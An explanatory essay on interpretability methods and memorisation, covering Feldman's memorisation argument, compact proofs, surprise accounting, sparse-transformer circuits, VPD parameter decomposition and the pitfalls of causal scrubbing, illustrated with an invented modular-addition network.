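A strange-looking example can still be useful. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learning algorithm must memorise some unusual examples to come close to the best possible accuracy on new ones. He measures memorisation by comparing two training runs:

memorisation of example i = P(gives label i after training on all examples) − P(gives label i after training without example i).

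By this measure, the invented network fully memorised the label 45 for (100, 20), because without that example it would answer 7.

Suppose a set of n training photographs includes just one picture of a certain kind of bird. If its label can't be predicted from the other pictures, the network has to memorise it. This is worthwhile if the bird appears in about one of every n photographs, because the network will then do better on new pictures of it. If the bird is far rarer, the network gains almost nothing. Both the more common and the far rarer birds can appear just once in the training data, so the algorithm can't distinguish them and has to memorise the labels of both to get the benefit.

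Feldman turns this into a lower bound:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the network gets wrong),

where τ is the average frequency of a case that appears exactly once in the training data. He calculates τ for 50,000 samples from 50,000 possible cases, with the i-th most common case having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples then appear once, and each one the network fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to the expected error. An algorithm that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, in a setting with ten equally common labels where the best possible error rate is about 15%.

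Experiments support the theory. Feldman reports that when he and Chiyuan Zhang removed memorised examples from the training data, image classifiers became significantly less accurate. They also found many unusual test images that the network could recognise only if it had memorised a similar training image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) is more cautious about the theory. It warns that memorising errors can harm a model when many labels are wrong, and that results proved in such theoretical settings may not extend to typical datasets.

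An explanation that drops everything a network memorised may therefore also drop correct answers to new questions. Using loss curvature to remove memorised text from a language model also removed many rare facts. A statistical test on the training data cannot separate the list's useful entries from its useless ones. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups.

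Feldman's argument is a good reason to include capital cities and rare birds in an explanation, even for someone who cares only about correct answers. It does not apply to the 383 wrong labels in the invented network, because the other training pairs are enough to learn the true sum. He says that memorising a wrong label is unnecessary in such a case and can even be harmful. The only reason to include the 383 errors is that the network outputs them.

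His memorised examples also differ from DeepMind's pure lookup, where one entry gives no information about another. The single bird photograph helps the network recognise other birds of the same kind. An explanation that lists the photograph as an isolated exception would leave out this effect, so the entry should cover "pictures like this one". The researcher has to find out which pictures the network treats as alike.

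### Compact proofs

Researchers who include memorised content need a way to weigh an explanation's completeness against its length. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) do this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by turning explanations into mathematical proofs. Each proof shows that a particular network's accuracy is at least some number b. A good explanation should allow a short proof with a high b. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

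They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks have a single attention head, which pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next one down, then copies whatever it attends to. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The proofs differ in how much of this explanation they use:

| Proof | Accuracy proved (average) | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
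|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Divide the network into its three paths and check fewer cases | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the whole interpretation | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers you would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely, even if every structural assumption in the proof were correct. Running the network on every input amounts to using a lookup table, which requires no understanding but is extremely long. Dividing the network into paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by less than five percentage points.

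The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume the worst about everything it leaves out. In what Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation, the proof gives the unexplained parts whatever values would hurt the model's performance most, rather than setting them to zero or an average. An explanation can't gain from omitting something inconvenient, because the omission lowers the bound. Among proofs of similar length, more faithful explanations also tended to give better bounds.

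Worst-case assumptions work poorly when the omitted parts are many small, unstructured errors. The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each of which is close to a much simpler one. When the team simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof gave no useful guarantee. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice.

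For the invented network, a proof about accuracy over all pairs could count the 383 exceptions as failures and still guarantee the full 97.0%. It would not have to state the wrong answers, which make up about half of the 5,100 bits, but it would have to show that whatever produces the exceptions doesn't change the other 12,386 answers. A proof about agreement with the training labels would have to account for each wrong answer, and the rule would not help with those. Gross and colleagues' compact-proof method favours shorter proofs but allows either score, so the researcher chooses the target.

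So far, the method has required very simple networks. The transformers in this study have no MLPs, and the team says the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. *Evaluating Explanations* still recommends using compact proofs to test the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, and cites further work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

### Surprise accounting

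ARC supported the work on compact proofs but sees problems with provable guarantees. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton describes an alternative, heuristic explanations. These don't have to assume the worst about unexplained parts. They can treat them as unrelated noise until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Surprise accounting is ARC's way of scoring them:

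total surprise = bits needed to state the explanation + surprise that remains once the explanation is known.

An outcome with probability P has a surprise of log₂(1/P) bits, so a certain outcome has none. A good explanation makes the total small.

Suppose we explain the invented network's table of answers as addition modulo 113, with a random wrong answer 3% of the time. Each correct sum then has a surprise of log₂(1/0.97) bits and each exception has a surprise of log₂(112/0.03) bits, for a total of about 5,100 bits across the table.

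| Explanation | Bits to state it | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87,100 | 87,100 |
| The whole table of answers | 87,100 | 0 | 87,100 |
| It adds, with 3% random errors | a line of text | 5,100 | 5,100 and a line |
| It adds, with the 383 exceptions listed | 5,100 and a line | 0 | 5,100 and a line |
| It always adds | a line of text | infinite | infinite |

Under surprise accounting, listing random exceptions gives the same total as stating only how common they are. The measure rules out an explanation that allows no exceptions, because such an explanation gives the answer 45 to (100, 20) a probability of zero. Finding a pattern in the exceptions lowers the total. If every wrong answer were the true sum plus one, including that pattern in the explanation would save about 2,600 bits. The measure therefore gives researchers a reason to investigate exceptions,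 but no reason to list them all once they have good evidence that the exceptions are random. Someone debugging the answer to (100, 20) would still need the list.

This calculation covers only outputs, whereas ARC wants explanations that draw on the structure of the network. It is less clear how to count bits for those explanations. In the discussion of the post, ARC acknowledged that its surprise accounting remained "somewhat ambiguous or informal". It was also considering other objectives for estimating the probability of very rare behaviour, such as the response to a planted trigger.

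According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, a page in a survey of AI safety research, this line of work now aims for methods that predict the distribution of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on a sample of inputs. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for researchers who hope to understand a network completely. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network but failed to fully understand it.

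## Extracting a circuit that the model really uses

Understanding every step of even a tiny network is hard, so researchers who study language models usually pick one behaviour and look for the smallest circuit that produces it. They often use an optimiser that removes components as long as the rest still do the task well. But the circuit only has to get the right answers, so if a shortcut gets them with fewer components than the model's own method needs, the optimiser will select the shortcut.

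### Sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron interacts with many others and even simple behaviours have large circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid this by training transformers with very few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, allowing fewer nonzero weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

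The models learned to predict Python code. Gao's team then wrote 20 small tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In another, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

To find the circuit for a task, the team divides the model into very small nodes. These are single neurons, and single entries in the lists of numbers that attention heads and MLP blocks read and write. Each node has an adjustable number, τ. If τ is positive, the node works as usual. Otherwise, mean ablation fixes its activation at the average over the training data. An optimiser then adjusts all the τ values to minimise

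task loss + penalty × number of nodes kept.

Switching a node on or off is an abrupt change with no slope for the optimiser to follow, so the team uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The team looks for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

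The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. It works in two steps:

1. The first MLP block produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark the model predicts.

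The neurons and attention channels that carry out these steps have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit. When Gao and colleagues instead ablated only the nodes in their circuits, the model did much worse on the tasks. The circuits therefore contain nodes that the full model needs, though this doesn't show that the nodes do the same job in the full model as in the circuit.

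A second circuit provides better evidence, because it can be used to predict a mistake that the complete model makes. The circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This method should fail on long lists. For example, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one opening bracket in 10 tokens. Gao's team tested the complete model on long nested lists and found that it made this mistake, as did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

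An explanation that said only "it counts brackets" would have predicted that the model answers correctly for every list. The circuit describes the model more accurately, as less reliable than that, and the team confirmed this description on behaviour that the pruning had never rewarded. However, the researchers extracted this circuit partly by hand, and each circuit they interpreted took about a day's work.

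Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. To partly address this, Gao's team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. When the team changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict the other type. The team describes these results as preliminary.

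### Circuits that do the task in a different way

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication with sparse transformers trained on simple stories. On two of three language tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits looked interpretable, but four other results suggested that the models did not really use them.

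One task was to continue a sentence about a named character with "he" or "she". The researcher replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that the answer was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. The model had never learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so size is somewhat informative. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and anyone who saw only its accuracy might conclude that the model knew the nonsense rule. Earlier studies had similarly found that selecting a subset of completely random weights in image models was enough to do well on some tasks.

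A circuit for the real pronoun task lacked an important step. In the full model, one attention head attends from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every word. The pruned model still gets the right answer because the circuit keeps only signals that are strong on names and weak on other words, so an average over the sentence contains little except the name. The full model's head also carries other information, so it has to attend to the name specifically.

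Some nodes also changed roles. One was active on male names in the full model and on female names in the circuit. Another node in the circuit distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. A researcher who labelled these nodes by studying the circuit would wrongly describe what they do in the full model.

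The fourth result was that a pruned circuit can fail on new inputs that the full model usually gets right. In a simplified version of indirect object identification, the model continues sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The prompts used for pruning always named one male and one female character, so a circuit could answer correctly by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the gender of the second. These two rules give different answers when both characters have the same gender. The full model answered 89% of the mixed-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender prompts correctly, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. The researcher pruned it 100 times, and 77 of the resulting circuits met the loss threshold. Many of these 77 got the same-gender prompts almost entirely wrong.

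This is the clearest of the four failures because it involves outputs as well as internal steps. The circuits did well on the pruning prompts but would have led a reader to expect errors the model rarely makes.

The replication that produced these circuits used a slightly different procedure from the one Gao's team used. It used zero ablation because that usually gave smaller circuits, but its author later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful. Mean ablation would have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The failures show that a small circuit with a low loss can be wrong, but because the procedures differed, they don't show that the string-closing circuit is wrong.

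### How layer normalisation helps a circuit cheat

Part of the problem comes from layer normalisation, a step in which a transformer divides a list of activations by its overall size to keep the numbers in a steady range. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 in favour of the right answer, for a total of 2. If layer normalisation divides by 10, their final contribution is 0.2. A circuit that keeps just two of these nodes adds only 0.2 before normalisation. But most of the rest of the model is also switched off, so the activations are smaller, and layer normalisation might divide by 0.5. The final contribution is then 0.4, so the circuit favours the right answer twice as strongly as the full model does, with a tenth of the nodes.

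The remedy is to record what the full model divides by on each input, and make the circuit divide by the same amounts. When the researcher did this, the circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss. The change improved the circuits' answers to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worsened them in the smaller one, so the loophole can't be the whole explanation. The researcher chose the pruning settings separately for each case, and cautioned that luck in choosing them might account for the difference.

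The replication is evidence against the pruning method, but it does not settle whether sparse training is worthwhile. Sparse models may still have simpler mechanisms. To show this, researchers would need to compare circuit sizes again, using circuits that pass a stricter test of faithfulness. Gao and colleagues had already written that mean ablation is an imperfect measure and that full confidence would require a test based on resampling.

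### Dividing the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. A research group now at Goodfire has developed three versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), both from 2025, worked mainly on toy models. The third, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the first to cover a full language model, although a small one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights.

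VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder.

Each part, or subcomponent, responds to one input pattern, v, by producing one output pattern, u. Merullo's team also divided matrices into parts of this form, but calculated the patterns from average activations and gradients. VPD learns the patterns, and it can use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. Training keeps the remainder small. Because the parts add up to the original weights, the decomposition can't introduce mechanisms that the model doesn't have, although it can still divide the model's mechanisms in a misleading way.

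A second network looks at the model's activations and predicts how important each subcomponent is for the current token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If g is that importance, VPD multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on. One with g = 0 can be on, off or anywhere between, and the model's output should stay the same whichever it is. VPD measures the change by the KL divergence between the original output and the output with these altered weights. It also penalises importance, so that the decomposition uses as few subcomponents as it can.

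The target here is the network's own output, including its mistakes, whereas pruning for task loss rewards right answers.

Requiring the model's output to stay the same under every combination of ablations is much stricter than requiring it only when all the unimportant parts are removed at once. Suppose one part adds 3 to an answer's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an ordinary circuit search could classify both as unimportant. But removing only one changes the score by 3, so both count as important under VPD's requirement, which is the better description of a model that uses them to balance each other.

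### Ablations chosen to break the explanation

Nobody can test every combination of ablations for thousands of subcomponents. SPD samples them at random, which can easily miss the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues found that if they trained only on random ablations, an optimiser could find others that made the model do worse than random guessing. VPD therefore trains against an adversary, a second optimiser that adjusts the values of r to damage the model's performance as much as possible. The adversary can't ablate subcomponents with g = 1, so if it does damage performance, the decomposition has wrongly marked something as unimportant.

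The finished decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 matter for any one token. Keeping only the ones that matter for each token raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the approximation is far from exact.

Bushnaq's team then looked for circuits made of these subcomponents. Given "The princess lost", the full model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The team searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that makes this prediction, once with the adversary and once without it:

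| Circuit | Probability of "her" with everything else off | Probability of "her" after the adversary's ablations |
|---|---|---|
| Found without the adversary (6 subcomponents) | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Found with the adversary (150 subcomponents) | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The small circuit is easy to interpret. Four of its six subcomponents carry information about the princess's gender to the word "lost", and the other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The circuit also works for "The lady lost". But the adversary's ablations, which involve only parts outside the circuit, almost eliminate the prediction. The researchers conclude that the circuit is enough to produce the predicted word but is far from a full account of how the model predicts it. They suspect that much earlier research on circuits has the same problem, because it was rarely tested for.

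Both circuits also give "her" a higher probability than the model does. The search at this stage rewarded only the probability of "her", not agreement with the model's whole distribution, so it did not penalise removing parts that favour other words. The circuits therefore help to explain why the model gives "her" a high probability, but not why it gives 41% to other words.

### Matching the outputs by different steps

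Changing the target to the network's own outputs doesn't by itself guarantee the right steps, as Bushnaq and colleagues found with transcoders. A transcoder replaces an MLP block with many simple units, only a few of which are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, the units can affect several later layers. Researchers use both to trace circuits in language models. Bushnaq's team trained transcoders to minimise the KL divergence from the model's outputs, then replaced all four MLP blocks with them at once.

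They did this in two ways. In one, each transcoder received the inputs that its block has in the original model. In the other, it received inputs that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Faithful substitutes should do about equally well in both. The table gives the increase in the model's loss for transcoders that each replace a single block:

| | Tested on original inputs | Tested with earlier errors |
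|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Those trained with earlier errors learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which the original MLP blocks do not need to do. As a group they matched the outputs well, but they described the individual blocks they replaced poorly. VPD did worse than the best transcoders under the conditions those transcoders were trained for, and Bushnaq's team regards this as the trade-off for not compensating for errors.

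### Why the adversary has to be limited

An adversary with complete freedom would reject good explanations too. A model can store more circuits than it has neurons, as long as it uses only a few of them at a time. The inactive circuits then share neurons with the active ones and slightly disturb them. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Most of this cancels, leaving a typical disturbance of about 0.1. An adversary that knows the input could remove the 50 or so that subtract, and the disturbance would grow to about 0.5. That could change the answer, even though the model was not really using any of these circuits.

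Bushnaq and colleagues prevent this by making the adversary choose one set of r values for a whole batch of text. The disturbances have different signs on different inputs, so a choice that exploits the noise on one input gains almost nothing on the others. To do serious damage, the adversary has to find a subcomponent, or a combination of them, that the decomposition wrongly marks as unimportant on many inputs. The team applies this rule in full when evaluating a decomposition. Training uses an approximation that takes less compute, in which the adversary's choices carry over from one batch to the next and change only slightly each time.

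The restriction also affects what an explanation may leave out, because the adversary can't distinguish random interference from a real effect that depends on one particular input. If a memorised answer has its own subcomponent, the restriction does no harm, since the adversary can switch that subcomponent off for the whole batch and change only the memorised answer. But in the addition model that Du's team studied, false answers depended on neurons that were also used for ordinary sums. Exposing what a decomposition omits about each false answer might require a different combination of ablations each time, which the restriction doesn't allow.

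Averaging adds to the problem, because an adversary that tries to raise the average gains little by targeting individual memories. Bushnaq's team tested the decomposition on 128 passages of 512 tokens, or 65,536 tokens in total. If an ablation destroyed one memorised answer and raised the KL divergence on that token by 10, the average would rise by only 0.00015. After 20 steps of the adversary's search, the average was already 0.83.

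Goodfire's researchers acknowledge in a footnote that their description is incomplete, because the inactive circuits it omits are "somewhat involved" in the output. These circuits matter only for very particular ablations on very particular inputs, so omitting them makes the description far shorter while keeping it mostly faithful. This is an idealisation in Sullivan's sense, and a reasonable one for random interference. Omitting memorised content would need a separate defence, because a memorised answer appears in the model's output even without ablation.

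Researchers also have to choose how hard the adversary should search. When it took 80 steps instead of 20, the average KL divergence rose from 0.83 to 3.8, and with 320 steps it reached 40. Giving all of the model's 50,277 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so at 320 steps the altered model was much worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring it for the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. They also expect that better methods could make decompositions considerably more robust than this one.

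### What VPD does with memorised examples

In the main text, Bushnaq's team uses "memorisation" to mean a fault in a decomposition, not the language model's memorisation of training examples. The team imagines a decomposition with a separate component for every input, each chosen to reproduce the model's output on that input alone. This giant lookup table would match every training example but reveal nothing about how the model works. VPD's requirement rules it out, because switching on the components made for other inputs would ruin the output.

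A memorised answer that the model really stores should pass the same test. If part of the invented addition network's weights only changed 7 to 45 on the pair (100, 20), that part would be important there and harmless to switch on or off everywhere else. VPD's simplicity penalty also favours rarely used parts, since it is larger for one subcomponent used half the time than for two used a quarter of the time each. In principle, the method could therefore separate memorised answers from general computation without anyone knowing the rule in advance. The published experiments, which cover pronouns, closing brackets, emoticons and patterns of attention, don't test this.

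Some practical choices would make such memories hard to find. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million. Suppose a memorised 48-token passage appears once in 100 million tokens, and a subcomponent is fully important for every token of it and for nothing else. Its average importance would be 0.48 in a million, so it would count as unused. The team also labelled only the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents, because the others were active too rarely for reliable labels. These choices are sensible for finding general mechanisms, but someone who wants to know what the model memorised would have to look among the subcomponents they leave out.

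### Several circuits can pass the same test

The 77 circuits in the replication came from one model, one task and one pruning procedure. The pruning runs differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. All the circuits met the same loss threshold, but they behaved very differently on same-gender prompts. A researcher who had pruned the model only once would have had a circuit with a good score and no sign that another run could have produced a different explanation.

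The two circuits for "The princess lost" also pass the same simple test, since each predicts "her" with high probability when everything else is off. For "The prince lost", Bushnaq's team found a third circuit of six subcomponents that predicts "his", and it still predicts "his" on the princess prompt. The team suggests that the model may treat male pronouns as the default unless something contradicts it. Testing on the prince prompt alone could not have shown whether the circuit detects a male character or predicts "his" by default.

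A test can distinguish two circuits only if it includes an input or an ablation on which they differ. If the prompts used to select a circuit contain no memorised examples, a circuit that reproduces what the model memorised can get the same score as one that does not, and the penalty on size then favours the second circuit.

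## Testing an explanation by its average loss

If the choice of inputs and ablations determines which circuits pass, researchers need a systematic way to choose them. In 2022, Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing, which derives the ablations from the explanation. A researcher first states what information each part of the model carries. If this statement is true, replacing certain activations should do no harm. The test makes as many of these replacements as possible and measures whether the average loss stays the same.

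### How causal scrubbing works

In Redwood's introductory example, a model receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. The third number and another activation, C, should not matter. The test has five steps:

1. Pick a random input, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its correct answer for scoring.
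2. Start at the output and work backwards. The output depends on D, which should be "yes" for (5, 6, 7). Pick another random input for which D should be "yes", say (8, 0, 4).
3. For (8, 0, 4), A should be "yes" and B should be "no". Take A from a random input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 2), and B from one whose second number is not, such as (9, 3, 5).
4. Take C, and anything else that should not matter, from randomly chosen inputs.
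5. Compute the output from these activations and score it against the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

The researcher repeats this many times and averages the loss. If the hypothesis is right, the model's average loss on these mixed inputs should be as low as the original model's.

The result is expressed as the percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − randomised loss) / (model's loss − randomised loss) × 100%.

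The randomised loss is the model's average loss when its outputs are shuffled among the inputs. A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged, and 0% if scrubbing raises it to the randomised loss. The score can exceed 100% if scrubbing lowers the average loss.

Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. In a balanced string, the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and no bracket closes before it has opened. The researchers' hypothesis was that two attention heads check the count and a third checks the nesting. The model's loss was 0.0003, the randomised loss was 4.30 and the scrubbed loss was 0.52, so the hypothesis recovered

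(0.52 − 4.30) / (0.0003 − 4.30) × 100% ≈ 88%.

The two counting heads also turned out to check that the string starts with an opening bracket. Adding this to the hypothesis raised the score to 93%. The researchers noted that the need for this correction would not have been clear from the earlier score alone.

A popular explanation of induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" the next time it sees "A", did worse under causal scrubbing. The simple version of the explanation recovered only 35% of the loss in a two-layer model. Redwood raised this to 86% by revising the explanation to let information flow along more pathways. The explanation of modular addition did better. A commenter on Redwood's post tested it with causal scrubbing and reported that it held up quite well.

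### The argument from noise

Redwood considered comparing the full distribution of outputs but preferred the average loss, because an explanation of every output would also have to explain noise, even in an untrained network.

A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a study of the method's failures, gives a more practical version of the argument. A researcher may want to know why a model does well on one dataset to predict whether it will do well on another. Understanding random interference won't help them predict this, but an explanation that doesn't reproduce the interference will score badly on KL divergence.

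Another commenter replies that something can look like noise on one dataset and matter a great deal on another. The commenter's example is a leftover memorised circuit, which might do no harm on average on the first dataset but ruin the model's performance on the second. Nanda's addition network was in a similar state just before cleanup. The argument from noise is therefore weakest when the goal is to predict how a model will generalise, which is the purpose its defender had in mind.

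### Interference as an unexplained error

To leave noise unexplained, Redwood puts it in a term of its own. In the toy model with one neuron, the task is to compute y = ax₁² + bx₂² from two independent random numbers with an average of zero. The model computes

ŷ = (cx₁ + dx₂)² + e = c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cdx₁x₂ + e,

where c, d and e are learned. The task needs the two squared terms, but 2cdx₁x₂ is interference that arises because both numbers share a neuron. The hypothesis covers only the squared terms.

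If c and d are both 1, the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 has an interference of 4, and scrubbing might replace this with −2 from another input. The average squared error stays about the same, because the interference keeps its typical size and was already unrelated to the other terms.

The error must be unstructured. Otherwise, as Redwood points out, another part of the model might compensate for the interference. Scrubbing would then disrupt that compensation and change the loss, so the explanation would have to describe the compensation too.

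### Do memorised answers count as unstructured?

The result of an average-loss test depends on which answers the loss treats as correct. Suppose the invented network's score for each answer is the sum of an addition score and a residual. The residual is zero for most pairs, but for each of the 383 exceptions it strongly favours the answer the network was taught. A researcher treats the residual as unexplained error and replaces each pair's residual with that of a random pair. The network now answers 7 to (100, 20) instead of 45, and some other pair may get the answer 45.

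| | Error rate before | Error rate after | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, scored against the true sums | 3.0% | 3.0% | 100% |
| Training pairs, scored against the training labels | 0% | 19% | 81% |

The hypothesis passes when the loss is measured against the true sums, because the exceptions have only moved to other pairs. But moving them raises the loss against the training labels, because the mislabelled pairs lose the answers they were taught and about a tenth of the other pairs get a wrong answer that belongs to a different pair. The wrong labels have no pattern across pairs, but each belongs to a particular pair, and the loss against the training labels depends on keeping them matched.

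A memorised fact fails the condition if correct answers lower the loss, because moving "Albania" to a prompt about Paris makes the model worse. Researchers who use the average loss must therefore explain memorised content that improves the score, but may be able to dismiss memorised errors as noise.

The residual is separate from the addition in this example, but it may not be in real networks. The low-IPR neurons Doshi's team associated with memorisation also helped to cancel unwanted terms in the addition, the kind of compensation that Redwood's condition excludes. In the models Du's team studied, the false answers relied on intermediate results of the rule, so a researcher could not treat them as an independent error.

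Listing the memorised examples in the hypothesis doesn't make them easy to test either. If the hypothesis is that an activation detects the pair (100, 20), the only equivalent input is (100, 20) itself, so the replacement changes nothing and the test can't fail. Redwood acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't test a claim about a property that only one input in the data has.

### Sine and cosine

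A reader of Redwood's appendix asked why the researchers did not compare the scrubbed model's output with the original model's on each input. In the reader's example, a network has learned y = sin(x), but the test data are unusual and the desired output is always 0. Over a full cycle, sin(x) and cos(x) both have an average squared error of ½, so a hypothesis that turns the network's sine into a cosine would recover all the loss. But the average squared distance between the two curves is 1, so the scrubbed model computes a very different function.

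Redwood replied that researchers can choose what to explain. To explain why the network fits a sine, they should measure its distance from sin(x). If they measure its distance from 0, they are asking why the network does as badly as it does, and a cosine does equally badly. The reader objected that nobody knows in advance which function a real network computes. Comparing outputs directly doesn't require knowing that function or having labelled data.

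Redwood answered that comparing outputs would not fully solve the problem. Suppose the network computes

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x).

A circuit with just one of these sine terms matches every output but leaves out two parts of the network that cancel each other. This is a good reason not to rely on outputs alone, but it doesn't support relying on average loss, because the circuit also has the same loss as the whole network. Redwood also concedes in its reply that comparing outputs would produce fewer false positives. Its remaining arguments are the one from noise and that researchers usually care more about loss than about distance from the original outputs.

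Researchers can also test a hypothesis by making replacements that should change the network's answer. In the addition network, for example, they could insert an activation from a pair that adds up to 8 and check whether the answer becomes 8. The approach in *Causal Abstraction* uses such replacements, while causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the model's performance unchanged. According to a comparison in the comments on Redwood's post, this is the main remaining difference between the two methods.

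### Errors that cancel

*Practical Pitfalls* tests causal scrubbing on small programs whose workings are known. The method did well on a program that correctly adds four digits in a fixed order. Each of the 24 possible orders was a hypothesis, and the scrubbed loss rose with the number of steps the hypothesis got wrong. The worst failures involved programs that made mistakes.

One such program receives two bits and should return 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It always returns the first bit, so it is right on two of the four possible inputs and wrong on the other two. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing can therefore replace the first bit at random, which makes the program right half the time on every input. The average loss is 0.5 in both cases. The original program does no better than shuffled outputs, so the recovery formula strictly gives zero divided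 by zero, but *Practical Pitfalls* counts this as 100% recovery.

The other example avoids this problem. The program should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last number, so scrubbing replaces that number at random:

| Last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
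| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |
| 1 or −1 | the same number | 50% | 2 |

The average error is still 2. Shuffled outputs have an average error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

*Practical Pitfalls* calls this cancellation and warns that it is more likely when the original model has a high loss. A model that makes no errors cannot improve on some inputs to offset damage on others. Memorised wrong answers make such improvement possible if the loss counts them as errors.

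The study recommends checking the loss on each input, which would expose both false hypotheses, and reports that Redwood's researchers had started to do this. But individual losses can still miss a change from one wrong answer to another. If scrubbing changed the network's answer for the pair (100, 20) from 45 to 60, both answers would be wrong and the pair would still count as one error. A researcher would have to compare the answers themselves to notice the change.

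### Worse than a constant guess

Redwood's most detailed hypothesis about the bracket model also specified where the three heads get their information. It recovered 72% of the loss, but the researchers later commented that its loss of 1.22 was worse than that of a constant guess. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, giving every string a 26% probability of being balanced would result in a loss of 0.573.

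| | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Most detailed hypothesis | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

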